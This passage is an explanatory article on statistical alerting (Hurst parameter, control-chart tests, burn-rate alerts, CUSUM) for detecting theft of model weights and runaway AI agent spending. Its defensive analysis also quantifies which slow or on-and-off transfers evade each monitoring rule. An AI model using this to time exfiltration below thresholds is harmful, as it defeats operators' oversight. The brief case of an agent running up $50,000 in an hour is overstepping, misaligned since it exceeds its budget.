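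Long-range dependence is a more serious problem. The correlation between distant samples fades so slowly that no window is long compared with the busy spells. *On the Self-similar Nature of Ethernet Traffic* (Leland, Taqqu and colleagues, 1994) reports this pattern in hundreds of millions of packets recorded between 1989 and 1992 on office networks at Bellcore, an American telephone research company. The bursts had no typical length, and smaller ones were nested inside larger ones at scales from milliseconds to hours.

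One test of the Bellcore data applies directly to window averages. The researchers took an hour of ordinary traffic from August 1989, counted the bytes in each of its 360,000 ten-millisecond intervals, and averaged the counts over back-to-back blocks of increasing length. If the counts were independent, the variance of the block averages would fall in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of counts in a block. It fell more slowly, roughly as *n* to the power −0.4.

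The usual measure of this behaviour is the Hurst parameter, *H*. *H-Probe* (2012), which concerns the estimation of traffic correlations, gives the variance of an average of *n* samples as proportional to *n* to the power 2*H* − 2. Taking the square root gives

standard deviation of the mean ≈ *σ* × *n*^(*H* − 1).

Independent samples have *H* = 0.5, which gives the square-root rule, so halving the noise takes a window four times as long. The Bellcore hour has *H* = 0.8, so the standard deviation of the average falls only as *n* to the power −0.2, and halving it takes a window 32 times as long.

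Applied to the one-minute samples of the running example, this greatly increases the margins:

| Window | Margin with independent samples (MB/s) | Margin with *H* = 0.8 (MB/s) | Extra data needed to reach the larger margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 16 | 16 | 1 GB |
| One hour | 2.07 | 7.1 | 25 GB |
| One day | 0.42 | 3.7 | 323 GB |

The average of a day's 1,440 samples now varies as much as an average of 18 independent samples would. Under the daily rule, almost a third of the weights can leave in a day before the average reaches the threshold. With the steady extra 4 MB/s, the hourly chance of an alarm drops from near certainty to about 4%, while the daily chance is about 61%. The thirty-day copy has only about a 0.02% chance of raising an alarm on any given day. Lengthening the window does not solve this, because a margin of 0.42 MB/s would require a window of about 150 years.

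An operator who wrongly assumed independence and kept the smaller margins would have the opposite problem, too many false alarms. About 12% of ordinary hours, or nearly three a day, would exceed the hourly threshold, and about a third of ordinary days would exceed the daily one. The false alarms would tend to cluster, which could easily look like a real incident.

It is uncertain how far the Bellcore result applies to a modern AI developer. In August 1989, the network connected about 140 machines and carried mainly file transfers, remote logins and email. *H* also varied a good deal. Leland and colleagues found values of about 0.85 to 0.95 for packet counts in ordinary hours, but only about 0.55 for external traffic in quiet hours, a value at which the square-root rule is nearly right. In one busy hour, *H* for external traffic rose from 0.82 in the first half to 0.94 in the second. The table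 therefore simplifies by extending a single value of *H* from one minute to a whole day.

More recently, *Time Series Analysis of Computer Network Traffic in a Dedicated Link Aggregation* (Millán, Lefranc and colleagues, 2021) also reported long-range dependence, this time in traffic from an application server with a fast internet connection, which is closer to the server group in the example. A plausible cause is that some transfers last far longer than most. *H-Probe* cites a proof that combining many sources that switch on and off produces long-range dependence if the on and off periods vary enough in length, with a few extremely long.

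A drifting baseline can produce much the same measurements. *A critical look at power law modelling of the Internet* (2009) warns that an estimate of *H* cannot prove long-range dependence, because changes in the underlying level of traffic may explain the estimate, and that no single estimation method is infallible. If traffic merely rises every morning and falls every night, a separate baseline for each hour of the day would remove much of the apparent noise. True long-range dependence would remain after that correction, so the margins would have to stay wide.

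An operator can measure the noise without knowing its cause by averaging past records over consecutive hours and calculating the standard deviation of those averages. In the running example, a standard deviation of about 0.5 MB/s would support the square-root rule, and one of about 1.8 MB/s would match *H* = 0.8. The noise in daily averages is harder to measure because a month of records provides only 30 of them, compared with 720 hourly averages. If busy spells can last for weeks, a single quiet month will also make the daily average look steadier than it is.

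## What do rules about duration add, and why combine a long window with a short one?

An average over a window reflects how much data left in total, but not whether it left in two minutes or sixty. To distinguish these cases, an operator can use a sustained-exceedance rule, which raises an alarm only if use stays above a threshold for a set time or for a set share of recent samples.

The strict form of a duration rule requires *k* samples in a row above the threshold, and a single lower reading resets the count to zero. The looser form requires *m* of the last *n* samples to be above the threshold, in any order. "Five in a row" is the same as "5 of the last 5", while "4 of the last 5" allows one low reading.

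### From factory charts to monitoring software

Factories used both forms long before cloud computing existed. Western Electric, the manufacturing arm of the American telephone company AT&T, taught its staff to plot measurements on a control chart, a graph with a centre line at the mean and limits three standard deviations to either side. Western Electric's *Statistical Quality Control Handbook* (1956) gives four tests for instability. A chart fails if any one of them is met, and all the points that count must lie on the same side of the centre line. The right-hand column applies the tests to the running example, where the mean is 10 MB/s and the standard deviation 4 MB/s:

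| Test | Equivalent for high readings in the example |
|---|---|
| 1 point more than 3 standard deviations from the mean | 1 minute above 22 MB/s |
| 2 of 3 successive points more than 2 standard deviations away | 2 of 3 minutes above 18 MB/s |
| 4 of 5 successive points more than 1 standard deviation away | 4 of 5 minutes above 14 MB/s |
| 8 successive points on one side of the mean | 8 minutes in a row above 10 MB/s |

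Longer runs have lower thresholds, set so that each pattern stays rare in ordinary operation. NIST's *What are Variables Control Charts?* gives the chance of each of the first three patterns as about 0.3%.

Using all four tests together produces more false alarms. NIST says that the first test alone gives a false alarm once in 371 points on average, and the full set once in about 92. With one-minute samples, the first test would give a false alarm about every six hours, and the full set about every hour and a half. An operator who looks only for high readings would see roughly half as many. Western Electric accepted the extra false alarms because the added tests also find real changes sooner.

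The four tests don't detect every change quickly. None of them responds to the small, steady rise in the twelve minutes tabulated earlier, although its average of 14 MB/s was high enough to cross a threshold on the twelve-minute mean. The longest run above the mean lasts five minutes and ends with the reading of 9 MB/s in minute 6.

Current monitoring tools offer the same two forms. In the open-source system Prometheus, a rule can include a "for" clause. Prometheus' *Alerting rules* explains that an alert becomes "pending" when its condition is first true, and fires only if the condition is still true at every check until the set time has passed. With a check every minute, a five-minute clause requires six high readings in a row. Grafana Labs' *Alert rule evaluation* describes a pending period that works the same way, and Google Cloud has a "retest window" in which every measurement must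 violate the threshold.

CloudWatch, Amazon's monitoring service, provides the looser form. AWS's *Alarm evaluation* lists three settings: the period each data point covers, the number of recent points to examine (*n*, called "evaluation periods"), and the number of those that must breach the threshold (*m*, called "datapoints to alarm"). AWS also offers the strict form for alarms written in Prometheus' query language, with a pending period of up to a day, according to AWS's *AlarmPromQLCriteria*.

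Missing data can disrupt either form. The AWS re:Post help page *Why did my CloudWatch alarm send me a notification* describes alarms that fire after one high reading because every other data point is missing and the customer has set missing points to count as breaches. Since flow logs can arrive ten minutes late, the operator has to decide in advance whether a gap counts as high, normal or no evidence.

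### How often ordinary traffic produces a run

Suppose the operator sets the threshold so that 5% of ordinary minutes exceed it. In the running example, that threshold is about 16.6 MB/s on the bell curve. A rule that alerts on any single sample above it would raise 72 false alarms a day.

If minutes are independent, requiring five high minutes in a row makes false alarms rare. The chance that five given minutes are all high is 0.05⁵, or one in 3.2 million. One in twenty of those stretches continues an earlier one, so separate false alarms come about 3.37 million minutes apart, or once every 6.4 years.

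High minutes in ordinary traffic are rarely independent of each other. If 5% of minutes are still high, but each high minute has a 60% chance of being followed by another, then 40% of high minutes end a run. This means that 0.05 × 0.4 = 2% of all minutes are the last in a run, so a new run starts every 50 minutes on average. A run must continue four times to reach five minutes, which has a chance of 0.6⁴, or 13%. Dividing 50 minutes by 0.13 gives a false alarm about every 6.4 hours.

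The two streams have the same proportion of high minutes, and histograms of their readings could look identical, but the second produces nearly nine thousand times as many false alarms. An operator who multiplies probabilities is assuming that the minutes are independent, and when they aren't, this causes a larger error with a duration rule than with an average.

False-alarm rates calculated for a control chart may not hold in practice. *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) calculates that a control chart of one factory's data would give a false alarm every 370 groups of measurements, or about every 12.3 hours of production. The chance of two false alarms in a row would be 7.3 in a million. Both figures assume that the groups are independent and normally distributed, but the factory's raw data were autocorrelated. The study rejected standard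 control charts because they would have stopped production far more often than the factory's own rules did.

Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2023), in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, warn that positive autocorrelation can cause many misleading signals. They say the usual remedy is to fit a model that predicts each reading from earlier ones and then monitor the prediction errors. Combining samples over longer periods also reduces autocorrelation but loses some information.

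Requiring a longer run is the simplest remedy, but each extra minute cuts false alarms only to 60% of their previous number, compared with 5% if the samples were independent. The operator in the example would have to require 14 high minutes in a row to reduce the rate to one false alarm in about 27 days. Counting runs in past records is a safer way to choose *k* than these formulas, provided the records are long enough to contain the rare long runs.

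### What the rules catch during an incident

An extra 10 MB/s in the running example would lift about 80% of minutes above the 16.6 MB/s threshold. If the minutes are independent, a given five-minute window has a 0.8⁵ = 33% chance of having all five minutes above the threshold. A "4 of 5" rule also allows one low minute in any of the five positions, which adds 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 41% and brings the chance to 74%.

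A missed window isn't a missed incident, since another window ends a minute later. The mean wait for an alarm is therefore a fairer comparison:

| | 5 in a row | 4 of the last 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time between false alarms, independent minutes | 6.4 years | 31 days |
| Time between false alarms, with the 60% chance of a repeat | 6.4 hours | 3.7 hours |
| Chance of catching a given five-minute window at an extra 10 MB/s | 33% | 74% |
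| Mean wait for the alarm at an extra 10 MB/s | 10 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
| Mean loss before the alarm | 6 GB | 3 GB |

If ordinary minutes were independent, the looser rule would look like a bad trade, with about 75 times as many false alarms to save less than five minutes. With realistic runs of busy minutes, it produces less than twice as many. AWS re:Post's *Understanding CloudWatch Alarm Evaluation* recommends "*m* out of *n*" for almost every alarm to reduce false positives. That is good advice for an operator who would otherwise alert on single readings, but moving from a strict rule to a looser one with the same *n* and threshold increases false alarms.

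Both rules do much worse on a small leak. At an extra 4 MB/s, only 26% of minutes exceed 16.6 MB/s, and five in a row take 19 hours to appear on average. By then, 275 GB has leaked, over a quarter of the weights. The hourly average caught the same leak in about an hour, after 14 GB. The duration rule is slow because it counts a reading of 16 MB/s as no evidence, although such readings are much more common during the leak than in ordinary traffic.

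Lowering the threshold recovers most of the lost evidence. An operator could require 15 minutes in a row above the ordinary mean of 10 MB/s. With independent samples, this rule would cause a false alarm about every 45 days and detect an extra 4 MB/s in 78 minutes on average, after a loss of 19 GB. Real traffic has long busy spells, so it would cause false alarms far more often. The rule would also need the full 15 minutes however fast the data was leaving, so an extra 100 MB/s would take 90 GB before the alarm. At that rate, a sliding hourly average reaches its threshold in about 75 seconds.

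### Six ways to alert on failures

The fixed delay is one of the main reasons Google advises against duration rules in its guidance for engineers who run online services. The guidance compares six designs for an alert about failed requests. In its example, the operator promises that 99.9% of requests will succeed over 30 days. The 0.1% that may fail is called the error budget. If every request failed, the budget would run out in about 43 minutes, which is 0.1% of 30 days.

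The burn rate is how fast the service uses its allowance, relative to the pace that would use it up exactly at the end of the 30 days. A constant failure rate of 0.1% gives a burn rate of 1. At 0.2%, the burn rate is 2 and the allowance lasts 15 days. A total outage gives a burn rate of 1,000.

The next table compares the designs in a total outage. The last column gives the reset time, which is how long the alert continues after the failures stop.

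| Design | Condition for an alert | Delay | Allowance used by then | Reset time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10-minute average reaches 0.1% | 0.6 seconds | 0.02% | up to 10 minutes |
| 2 | 36-hour average exceeds 0.1% | 2 min 10 s | 5% | about 36 hours |
| 3 | 1-minute rate stays above 0.1% for an hour | 1 hour | about 140% | about a minute |
| 4 | 1-hour average exceeds 3.6% | 2 min 10 s | 5% | 58 minutes |
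| 5 | 1-hour average exceeds 1.44%, or 6-hour average exceeds 0.6%, or 3-day average exceeds 0.1% | 52 seconds | 2% | up to 3 days |
| 6 | As design 5, with a 24-hour average added, but a shorter average must also exceed each limit | 52 seconds | 2% | 5 minutes for the 1-hour alert |

The first design is fast and misses almost nothing, but it has poor precision, the share of alarms that correspond to real incidents. A service could set it off 144 times a day, once for every ten-minute window, and still meet its target for the month. The second design alerts only after failures have used 5% of the allowance. This makes each alert more meaningful, but the alert continues for a day and a half after the problem ends.

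The third design, the duration rule, responds no faster to a total outage than to a failure rate of 0.2%, and by the time it fires in the outage, the service has exceeded its monthly allowance for failures. The required duration also starts over whenever the failure rate dips below the threshold. In Google's example, a service fails completely for five minutes in every ten and is monitored with a five-minute average and a required duration of ten minutes. The alert never fires, although each failure uses almost 12% of the month's allowance. At that pace, the allowance would run out in under an hour and a half.

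An intermittent data transfer, such as the on-and-off rise described earlier, would evade the rule in the same way. It adds traffic for only two minutes at a time, so the rule would trigger only if random variation helped keep traffic high for five minutes in a row.

Unlike Google, Robust Perception's *For Clause*, a lesson from a Prometheus training company, recommends a "for" clause of at least five minutes on every alert, so that brief blips do not wake anyone. Google partly agrees, accepting that a very short duration can sometimes filter out momentary noise. At an extra 100 MB/s, a five-minute wait lets out up to 30 GB, or 3% of the weights. An operator might tolerate that, but an hour's wait lets out up to 36%.

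### Where the figure of 14.4 comes from

Design 4 replaces the waiting time with a limit on the burn rate. Let *T* be the length of the allowance period, *w* the length of the window, and *f* the share of the allowance that is worth an alarm. At a burn rate of 1, a service uses *w* / *T* of its allowance during the window. At a burn rate of *B*, it uses *B* times as much, so

*f* = *B* × *w* / *T*, and therefore *B* = *f* × *T* / *w*.

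For 5% of a 30-day allowance used in one hour, the result is 0.05 × 720 hours / 1 hour = 36. Multiplying this by the permitted failure rate of 0.1% gives the 3.6% in the table.

It also follows from the formula that a burn-rate rule alerts sooner in a more severe incident. If the actual burn rate is *b* and no failures came before, the sliding average reaches its limit after *w* × *B* / *b*, so an incident twice as severe triggers the alert in half the time. The share of the allowance used by then is always *f*, as long as the incident is severe enough to reach the limit. With a duration rule, the delay is fixed and the loss grows with severity.

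That last condition is the weakness of design 4. As mentioned earlier, a constant burn rate of 35 never triggers it. Design 5 covers the gap with several limits at once. Google suggests 2% of the allowance in an hour as a reason to interrupt someone, which gives

*B* = 0.02 × 720 / 1 = 14.4.

The same formula gives the other limits, including the 24-hour one that Google adds in design 6:

| Share of allowance used | Long window | Burn rate | Short window | Response |
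|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 14.4 | 5 minutes | page |
| 5% | 6 hours | 6 | 30 minutes | page |
| 10% | 24 hours | 3 | 2 hours | ticket |
| 10% | 3 days | 1 | 6 hours | ticket |

A page is a message that interrupts an engineer at once, even at night, while a ticket joins a queue for the next working day. The choice depends on how soon the allowance would run out. At a burn rate of 14.4, it would last 50 hours, so the engineer cannot wait until after a weekend. At a burn rate of 2, it would last 15 days, and the three-day rule would issue a ticket after 36 hours, leaving nearly two weeks to deal with the cause.

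The number 14.4 depends entirely on the inputs to the formula. Splunk's *Burn rate alerts* lists the same 14.4 and 6 for a 30-day allowance, but for a 7-day allowance it uses 10% in an hour and 20% in six hours. The formula then gives 0.10 × 168 / 1 = 16.8 and 0.20 × 168 / 6 = 5.6, which match Splunk's limits. An operator who copied 14.4 into a system with a weekly allowance would get an alarm at about 8.6% of the allowance instead of 2%.

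Using several limits also produces multiple alerts for one event. A sudden outage can break the one-hour, six-hour and three-day limits within minutes of each other, so Google recommends suppressing the duplicates. Google also lists having many settings to maintain as a disadvantage.

### Pairing a long window with a short one

Long windows have a long reset time, so an engineer who answers a page can't tell from the one-hour average whether requests are still failing.

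Design 6 adds a second condition, so the alert fires only while both the one-hour average and the five-minute average exceed the same limit. The long window shows that enough of the allowance has been used to matter, and the short window shows that it is still being used up. Google suggests making the short window one-twelfth as long as the long one, which gives the 5 minutes, 30 minutes, 2 hours and 6 hours in the table. It offers this fraction as a guideline, without a derivation.

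Google illustrates the effect with a service in which 15% of requests fail for ten minutes. The five-minute average crosses its limit almost immediately, and the alert starts about five minutes later, when the one-hour average crosses its limit too. Once the failures stop, the five-minute average falls below its limit within about five minutes, which ends the alert. The one-hour average alone would have kept the alert going for about another hour.

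Requiring the five-minute average to be over its limit as well barely delays detection. A sliding average can rise only when the newest reading is higher than the one that drops out of the window. So when the one-hour average crosses its limit, recent readings are usually high and the five-minute average is already over its limit.

Dedesko and Mariani (2025) implement this design in *How to implement multi-window, multi-burn-rate alerts with Grafana Cloud*. Their alert fires if the one-hour and five-minute failure rates both exceed 14.4 times the permitted rate, or if the six-hour and thirty-minute rates both exceed 6 times the permitted rate. A template later in the article sets a pending period of ten minutes. Adding that period to the burn-rate alert would bring back the fixed delay, and a total outage would use about a quarter of the month's allowance before the alert fired.

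Outbound traffic is noisier than a failure rate, so the short window is harder to set. In the running example, the hourly threshold was 12.07 MB/s, four standard deviations above the mean. If samples are independent, a five-minute average has a standard deviation of 4 / √5 = 1.8 MB/s, so it exceeds 12.07 MB/s about 12% of the time in ordinary traffic.

The short window should use the same 12.07 MB/s threshold as the hourly window. During a steady leak of an extra 4 MB/s, the five-minute average exceeds that threshold about 86% of the time. If the short window's threshold were also set four standard deviations above the mean, at about 17.2 MB/s, the five-minute average would exceed it only about 4% of the time, and the pair would seldom raise an alarm even when the hourly average was over its threshold. The lower threshold gives the short window a high false-alarm rate on its own, but this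 is acceptable because the hourly average must also be over the threshold.

The drawback is that the paired alarm flickers somewhat. If somebody sends an extra 100 MB/s for two minutes, the alarm starts during the transfer and stops within about five minutes of the transfer ending. But over the next fifty minutes or so, while the hourly average is still high, chance rises in the five-minute average will set it off again for a minute or two at a time. Prometheus's "keep_firing_for" setting can reduce this by holding an alert on for a set time after its condition was last true. Holding it for five minutes would join many of the flickers together, but would also add five minutes to the reset time.

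A short reset time is useful in a security incident only if the alarm leaves a record. An engineer can reasonably treat a failure that has ended as less urgent, but a transfer that has ended may mean that a thief has finished. The operator should therefore use the short window to tell responders whether there is still a transfer to stop, and keep the case open until someone has explained the traffic.

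### From failed requests to outbound data

Operators can calculate a burn rate for any resource with an allowance, and can page someone for a fast loss and issue a ticket for a slow one. A service that promises 99.9% success has already set its allowance for failures. No similar promise to customers sets an allowance for stolen data, so an operator who wants a burn rate for outbound data has to choose an allowance first.

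Paid calls to a model come closest to the original case, because a company normally has a budget for them. Suppose the company whose accounting agent ran up $50,000 in under an hour had budgeted $100,000 a month for the agent's calls. Two per cent of that is $2,000, which the loop would have spent in less than two and a half minutes. If call counts arrived five minutes late and the operator converted them to dollars, the alarm would have come after about $6,200 had been spent. Approved processor hours could similarly serve as an allowance for a computing job, but tracking them would not reveal work that displaced the job without using extra hours.

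Excess outbound data is also harder to measure than failed requests. Software labels each failed request, and a healthy service has few of them, but no label marks which bytes are excess. The operator can only estimate the excess by subtracting the baseline from the total, so the estimate includes all the ordinary variation in traffic.

Suppose the operator allows 100 GB of unexplained data every 30 days, a tenth of the weights. Google's threshold of 2% in an hour would then be 2 GB, or an extra 0.56 MB/s. That is about one standard deviation of the hourly average, even if the samples are independent, so roughly 14% of ordinary hours would exceed it, causing more than three false alarms a day. The allowance would have to be about 370 GB, more than a third of the weights, for the 2% rule to match the earlier hourly margin of 2.07 MB/s.

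An allowance for the group's total traffic would avoid the subtraction but protect very little. At 10 MB/s, the servers send about 26 TB in 30 days. If the operator allowed 30 TB, the 2% alarm threshold would be 600 GB. Ordinary traffic uses only 36 GB of that in an hour, so a thief could copy more than half the weights in an hour before the alarm went off.

Stolen data also accumulates from month to month, whereas a service that used 90% of its error budget in March can start again in April. Someone taking 90 GB a month would have the full terabyte in just over eleven months without ever exceeding a monthly allowance of 100 GB. A renewable allowance limits the speed of a theft, so an operator who wants to limit the total has to keep a count that does not reset.

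An alarm can be useless if the allowance is too large or too small. Google points out that a service with a 90% success target could never trigger the 14.4 limit, because even a total outage is a burn rate of 10. An outbound allowance is similarly too large if the network connection cannot carry 2% of it in an hour. With a 99.999% target, a total outage uses up the monthly allowance in 26 seconds, before many monitoring systems have collected a reading. If a server can send a small, valuable file within one sampling interval, no window will trigger the alarm in time to stop it.

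Low traffic also causes problems. Google describes a service with ten requests an hour and a 99.9% target, where a single failure uses 13.9% of the month's allowance. The failure rate for that hour is 10%, a burn rate of 100. An account that makes ten calls to a model in an hour would look equally erratic if the operator measured its use as a multiple of normal, since one small batch job could raise it twentyfold. Google suggests combining related low-traffic services to reduce the effect of chance events, but warns that the complete failure of one service may then go unnoticed. Grouping small accounts could likewise hide a rise confined to one account, but it could also let an operator detect copying spread across many.

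## Can a running total detect slow leaks sooner than a fixed window?

Back-to-back windows discard evidence at every boundary. Suppose five hourly averages in a row are 11.03 MB/s in the running example. Each is below the hourly threshold of 12.07 MB/s, so no alarm goes off. But if samples are independent, ordinary traffic averages 11.03 MB/s or more in only about one five-hour stretch in 260,000. A running total carries the evidence from one hour into the next.

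### Page's running total

The British statistician E. S. Page published the standard method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, in 1954. The operator picks a reference level *R*, a little above the baseline mean, and a threshold *h*, which now applies to the total and not to single readings. Each reading *X*ₜ changes the total as follows:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *X*ₜ − *R*).

The monitor subtracts the reference level from each reading, adds the result to the running total, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds *h*.

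To detect a rise of a particular size, Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a university lecture, puts the reference level halfway between the ordinary mean and the raised one. For an extra 4 MB/s, that is 12 MB/s. A common textbook threshold is five standard deviations, here 20 MB/s. In these ten invented readings, the leak starts in minute 4:

| Minute | Reading (MB/s) | Reading minus 12 | Total |
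|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | −4 | 0 |
| 2 | 14 | +2 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | −5 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | +4 | 4 |
| 5 | 13 | +1 | 5 |
| 6 | 19 | +7 | 12 |
| 7 | 11 | −1 | 11 |
| 8 | 17 | +5 | 16 |
| 9 | 14 | +2 | 18 |
| 10 | 15 | +3 | 21 (alarm) |

The alarm comes in the seventh minute of the leak, although no single reading exceeds 19 MB/s.

The subtraction keeps the total low in normal conditions, when readings average 2 MB/s below the reference level. A plain sum of deviations from the mean would wander away from zero. After a day of ordinary one-minute samples, its standard deviation would be about 150 MB/s, so it would often cross a threshold of 20 without any leak. Without the reset, a quiet night would build up a large negative total, and a leak that began in the morning would have to cancel it before the total could rise above zero.

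After the alarm, responders can also use the total to estimate when the leak began and how much data was lost. Bourazas estimates that the change began just after the last zero, which here correctly gives minute 4. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, estimates the new mean by dividing the total by the number of readings since that zero and adding the reference level. This gives 12 + 21 / 7 = 15 MB/s, a little above the true 14. Responders would estimate a loss of 5 MB/s for seven minutes, or 2.1 GB.

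With the same settings, CUSUM also distinguishes the three twelve-minute streams in the table near the start. The total rises to 14 during the harmless burst, then falls back. The steady rise, which none of the four Western Electric tests detected, triggers an alarm in minute 9, and the on-and-off rise triggers one in minute 6.

### Roberts's weighted average

Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, credit Roberts with introducing another way to use old readings, in 1959. The exponentially weighted average is a window with no sharp edge, because each reading counts for less as it ages. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, a set of university notes, gives its original name as the geometric moving average. The formula is

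*Z*ₜ = *λ* *X*ₜ + (1 − *λ*) *Z*ₜ₋₁,

where *λ* is a number between 0 and 1 and the average starts at the baseline mean. With *λ* = 0.2, the latest reading has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and the one before that 12.8%. A *λ* near 1 makes the rule behave like a threshold on single readings, while a small *λ* makes it behave more like CUSUM.

Once the weighted average has settled, its standard deviation is *σ*√(*λ* / (2 − *λ*)). For *λ* = 0.2 this is a third of *σ*, the same as for a plain average of nine independent samples. The textbook chapter sets the threshold 2.938 of these standard deviations from the mean, or about 13.9 MB/s in the running example. After the ten readings above, the weighted average is 13.84 MB/s, just below the threshold, so CUSUM gives the earlier alarm. In the chapter's own example, though, the weighted average crosses its limit two readings before CUSUM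 does.

Both methods store only one number per stream, whereas a sliding hourly average needs the last sixty readings. This difference in storage matters for a company that monitors thousands of accounts.

### Average run lengths

One set of ten readings can't settle which rule is faster. The chapter therefore compares average run lengths for two-sided charts, which react to falls as well as rises. The CUSUM has its reference level half a standard deviation from the mean and a threshold of five standard deviations:

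| Shift in the mean | In the running example | Single reading beyond 3 standard deviations | CUSUM | Weighted average, *λ* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 2 MB/s | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 4 MB/s | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 8 MB/s | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 12 MB/s | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the single-reading chart, and it also produces fewer false alarms. The single-reading chart is faster for a shift of three standard deviations, and according to the chapter, people often run the two together.

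An operator worried about theft can ignore falls in traffic, so it can use a one-sided CUSUM. According to *XCHART Statement*, documentation for the SAS statistical software, a one-sided CUSUM with the same settings averages 931 readings between false alarms and still detects the one-standard-deviation rise in an average of 10.4 readings. With one-minute samples, that is a false alarm every 15.5 hours, which is still far too often.

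Raising *h* reduces false alarms much faster than it lengthens the delay. Bourazas gives an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund that covers both. Let *d* be the distance from the current mean up to the reference level, and measure *d* and *h* in standard deviations. Then

average run length ≈ (*e*ˣ − *x* − 1) / (2*d*²), with *x* = 2*d*(*h* + 1.166).

In ordinary traffic *d* is positive, so the run length grows exponentially with *h*. During a leak large enough to lift the mean above the reference level, *d* is negative and *e*ˣ is close to zero, so the run length grows roughly in proportion to *h*. Raising *h* from 5 to about 12.6 standard deviations makes false alarms 2,000 times rarer, or one every 3.6 years, the same rate as the back-to-back hourly rule. The mean time to detect a leak of an extra 4 MB/s rises only from 10 to about 25 minutes, during which about 6 GB leaks.

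CUSUM can also start above zero when the operator suspects a problem. The chapter cites Lucas and Crosier's finding that starting the total at half the threshold cuts the mean wait for detection from 10.4 readings to 6.35, while the mean run before a false alarm falls only from 465 readings to 430. This would suit a service that has just come back online after an incident, when the repair may not have worked.

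### What CUSUM is optimal for

A rule that is faster in one table may not be the fastest possible. Lorden's *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971) frames the comparison as an optimisation problem. Tajer and Heydari's *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (2026) explains that Lorden judges a rule by its worst mean delay, over every time at which the change could begin and every history of readings before it. Only rules that meet a minimum average run length in normal conditions are compared. For CUSUM, the worst history is one that leaves the total at zero just before the leak.

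Lorden proposed simple rules that approach the best possible performance as false alarms become very rare. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that Page's rule is exactly optimal even when false alarms are not very rare. The theorem applies when the readings are independent and the operator knows how they vary before and after the change. In the running example, the operator would need to know the size of the leak.

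The same theory gives a formula for the delay. The likelihood ratio of a reading is how many times more probable the reading is with the leak than without it. Apart from a scale factor, CUSUM adds up the logarithms of these ratios. Ordinary traffic can make the leak look *A* times more probable, counting from any given minute, with a chance of at most 1 / *A*. So if the operator wants *γ* readings between false alarms on average, *A* should be about *γ*, and the logarithms have to add up to about log *γ*. During the leak, they rise by an average amount *I* per reading, which gives

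delay ≈ log *γ* / *I*.

*Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) gives this formula, where *I* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the readings are with and without the change. For bell-curve readings whose mean rises by *δ* standard deviations, *I* = *δ*² / 2. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of the statistician T. L. Lai's work, says that the formula also holds under a less pessimistic criterion due to Pollak, which averages over past histories instead of taking the worst one.

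Halving the leak therefore cuts the information in each reading to a quarter. If the operator retunes the CUSUM to the smaller leak, detection takes about four times as long and about twice as much data is lost. With the hourly average, halving a leak that equaled the margin made detection take 22 times as long.

### The leak that took 44 hours to find

The hourly rule took 44 hours on average to detect a leak of 1.03 MB/s, by which time 163 GB had been lost. In one-minute samples, this leak is 0.258 standard deviations, so *I* is 0.033. The rule's false-alarm rate of one in 3.6 years makes *γ* about 1.9 million minutes, whose natural logarithm is 14.5. Dividing that by *I* gives about 434 minutes, so CUSUM should detect the leak in roughly 7 hours, after 27 GB has been lost.

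This first-order approximation keeps only the term that dominates when false alarms are extremely rare. Siegmund's formula is more precise and gives about 5 hours and 19 GB. With this formula, the reference level is 10.52 MB/s and the threshold is 167 MB/s, which amounts to 10 GB of data above the reference level. Both estimates assume independent readings that follow a bell curve and a CUSUM tuned to this exact leak.

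Much of the improvement is due to one hour being a poor choice of window for this leak. With back-to-back six-hour windows and the same false-alarm rate, each window has a 91% chance of catching the leak. If the leak starts at the beginning of a window, the mean time to detection is 6.6 hours and the loss is about 25 GB, which is not much worse than with CUSUM. A running total is most useful to an operator who doesn't know how long the window should be, because it covers all the time since the total was last zero. The operator has to choose a reference level instead of a window length.

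CUSUM raises false alarms much more often when readings are autocorrelated. Bourazas describes a CUSUM designed to give one false alarm every 200 readings. When half of each reading's deviation from the mean carries over to the next reading, it gives one every 38. A rough calculation suggests that the same carry-over in the running example would cause a false alarm every two or three days instead of every 3.6 years.

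Raising *h* to restore the original rate would lengthen the mean wait to about 13 hours and increase the loss to 50 GB. But the hourly average degrades more. With its margin widened to 3.5 MB/s, a thief taking 1.03 MB/s would have a slightly better than even chance of copying all the weights before any alarm. Like Zwetsloot and colleagues, Bourazas recommends monitoring prediction errors as the remedy.

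If the traffic had the long-range dependence that Leland and colleagues found, retuning the window or the running total would not help much. The leak would be little more than one standard deviation of the daily average, so the readings would contain too little evidence for either method to detect it reliably.

### When the size of the leak is unknown

An operator rarely knows the size of a leak in advance. The next table gives the mean wait and loss for CUSUMs tuned to two different leaks. The values come from Siegmund's formula except in the top row, where the extra traffic is much larger than the noise. The smaller leak, 0.39 MB/s, would copy the weights in thirty days. Both CUSUMs produce a false alarm every 3.6 years on average.

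| Extra rate (MB/s) | CUSUM tuned to 1.03 MB/s | CUSUM tuned to 0.39 MB/s |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 minutes, 12 GB | 4 minutes, 24 GB |
| 4 | 48 minutes, 12 GB | 98 minutes, 24 GB |
| 1.03 | 5 hours, 19 GB | 7.3 hours, 27 GB |
| 0.52 | 31 hours, 57 GB | 18 hours, 34 GB |
| 0.39 | 98 hours, 137 GB | 29 hours, 40 GB |

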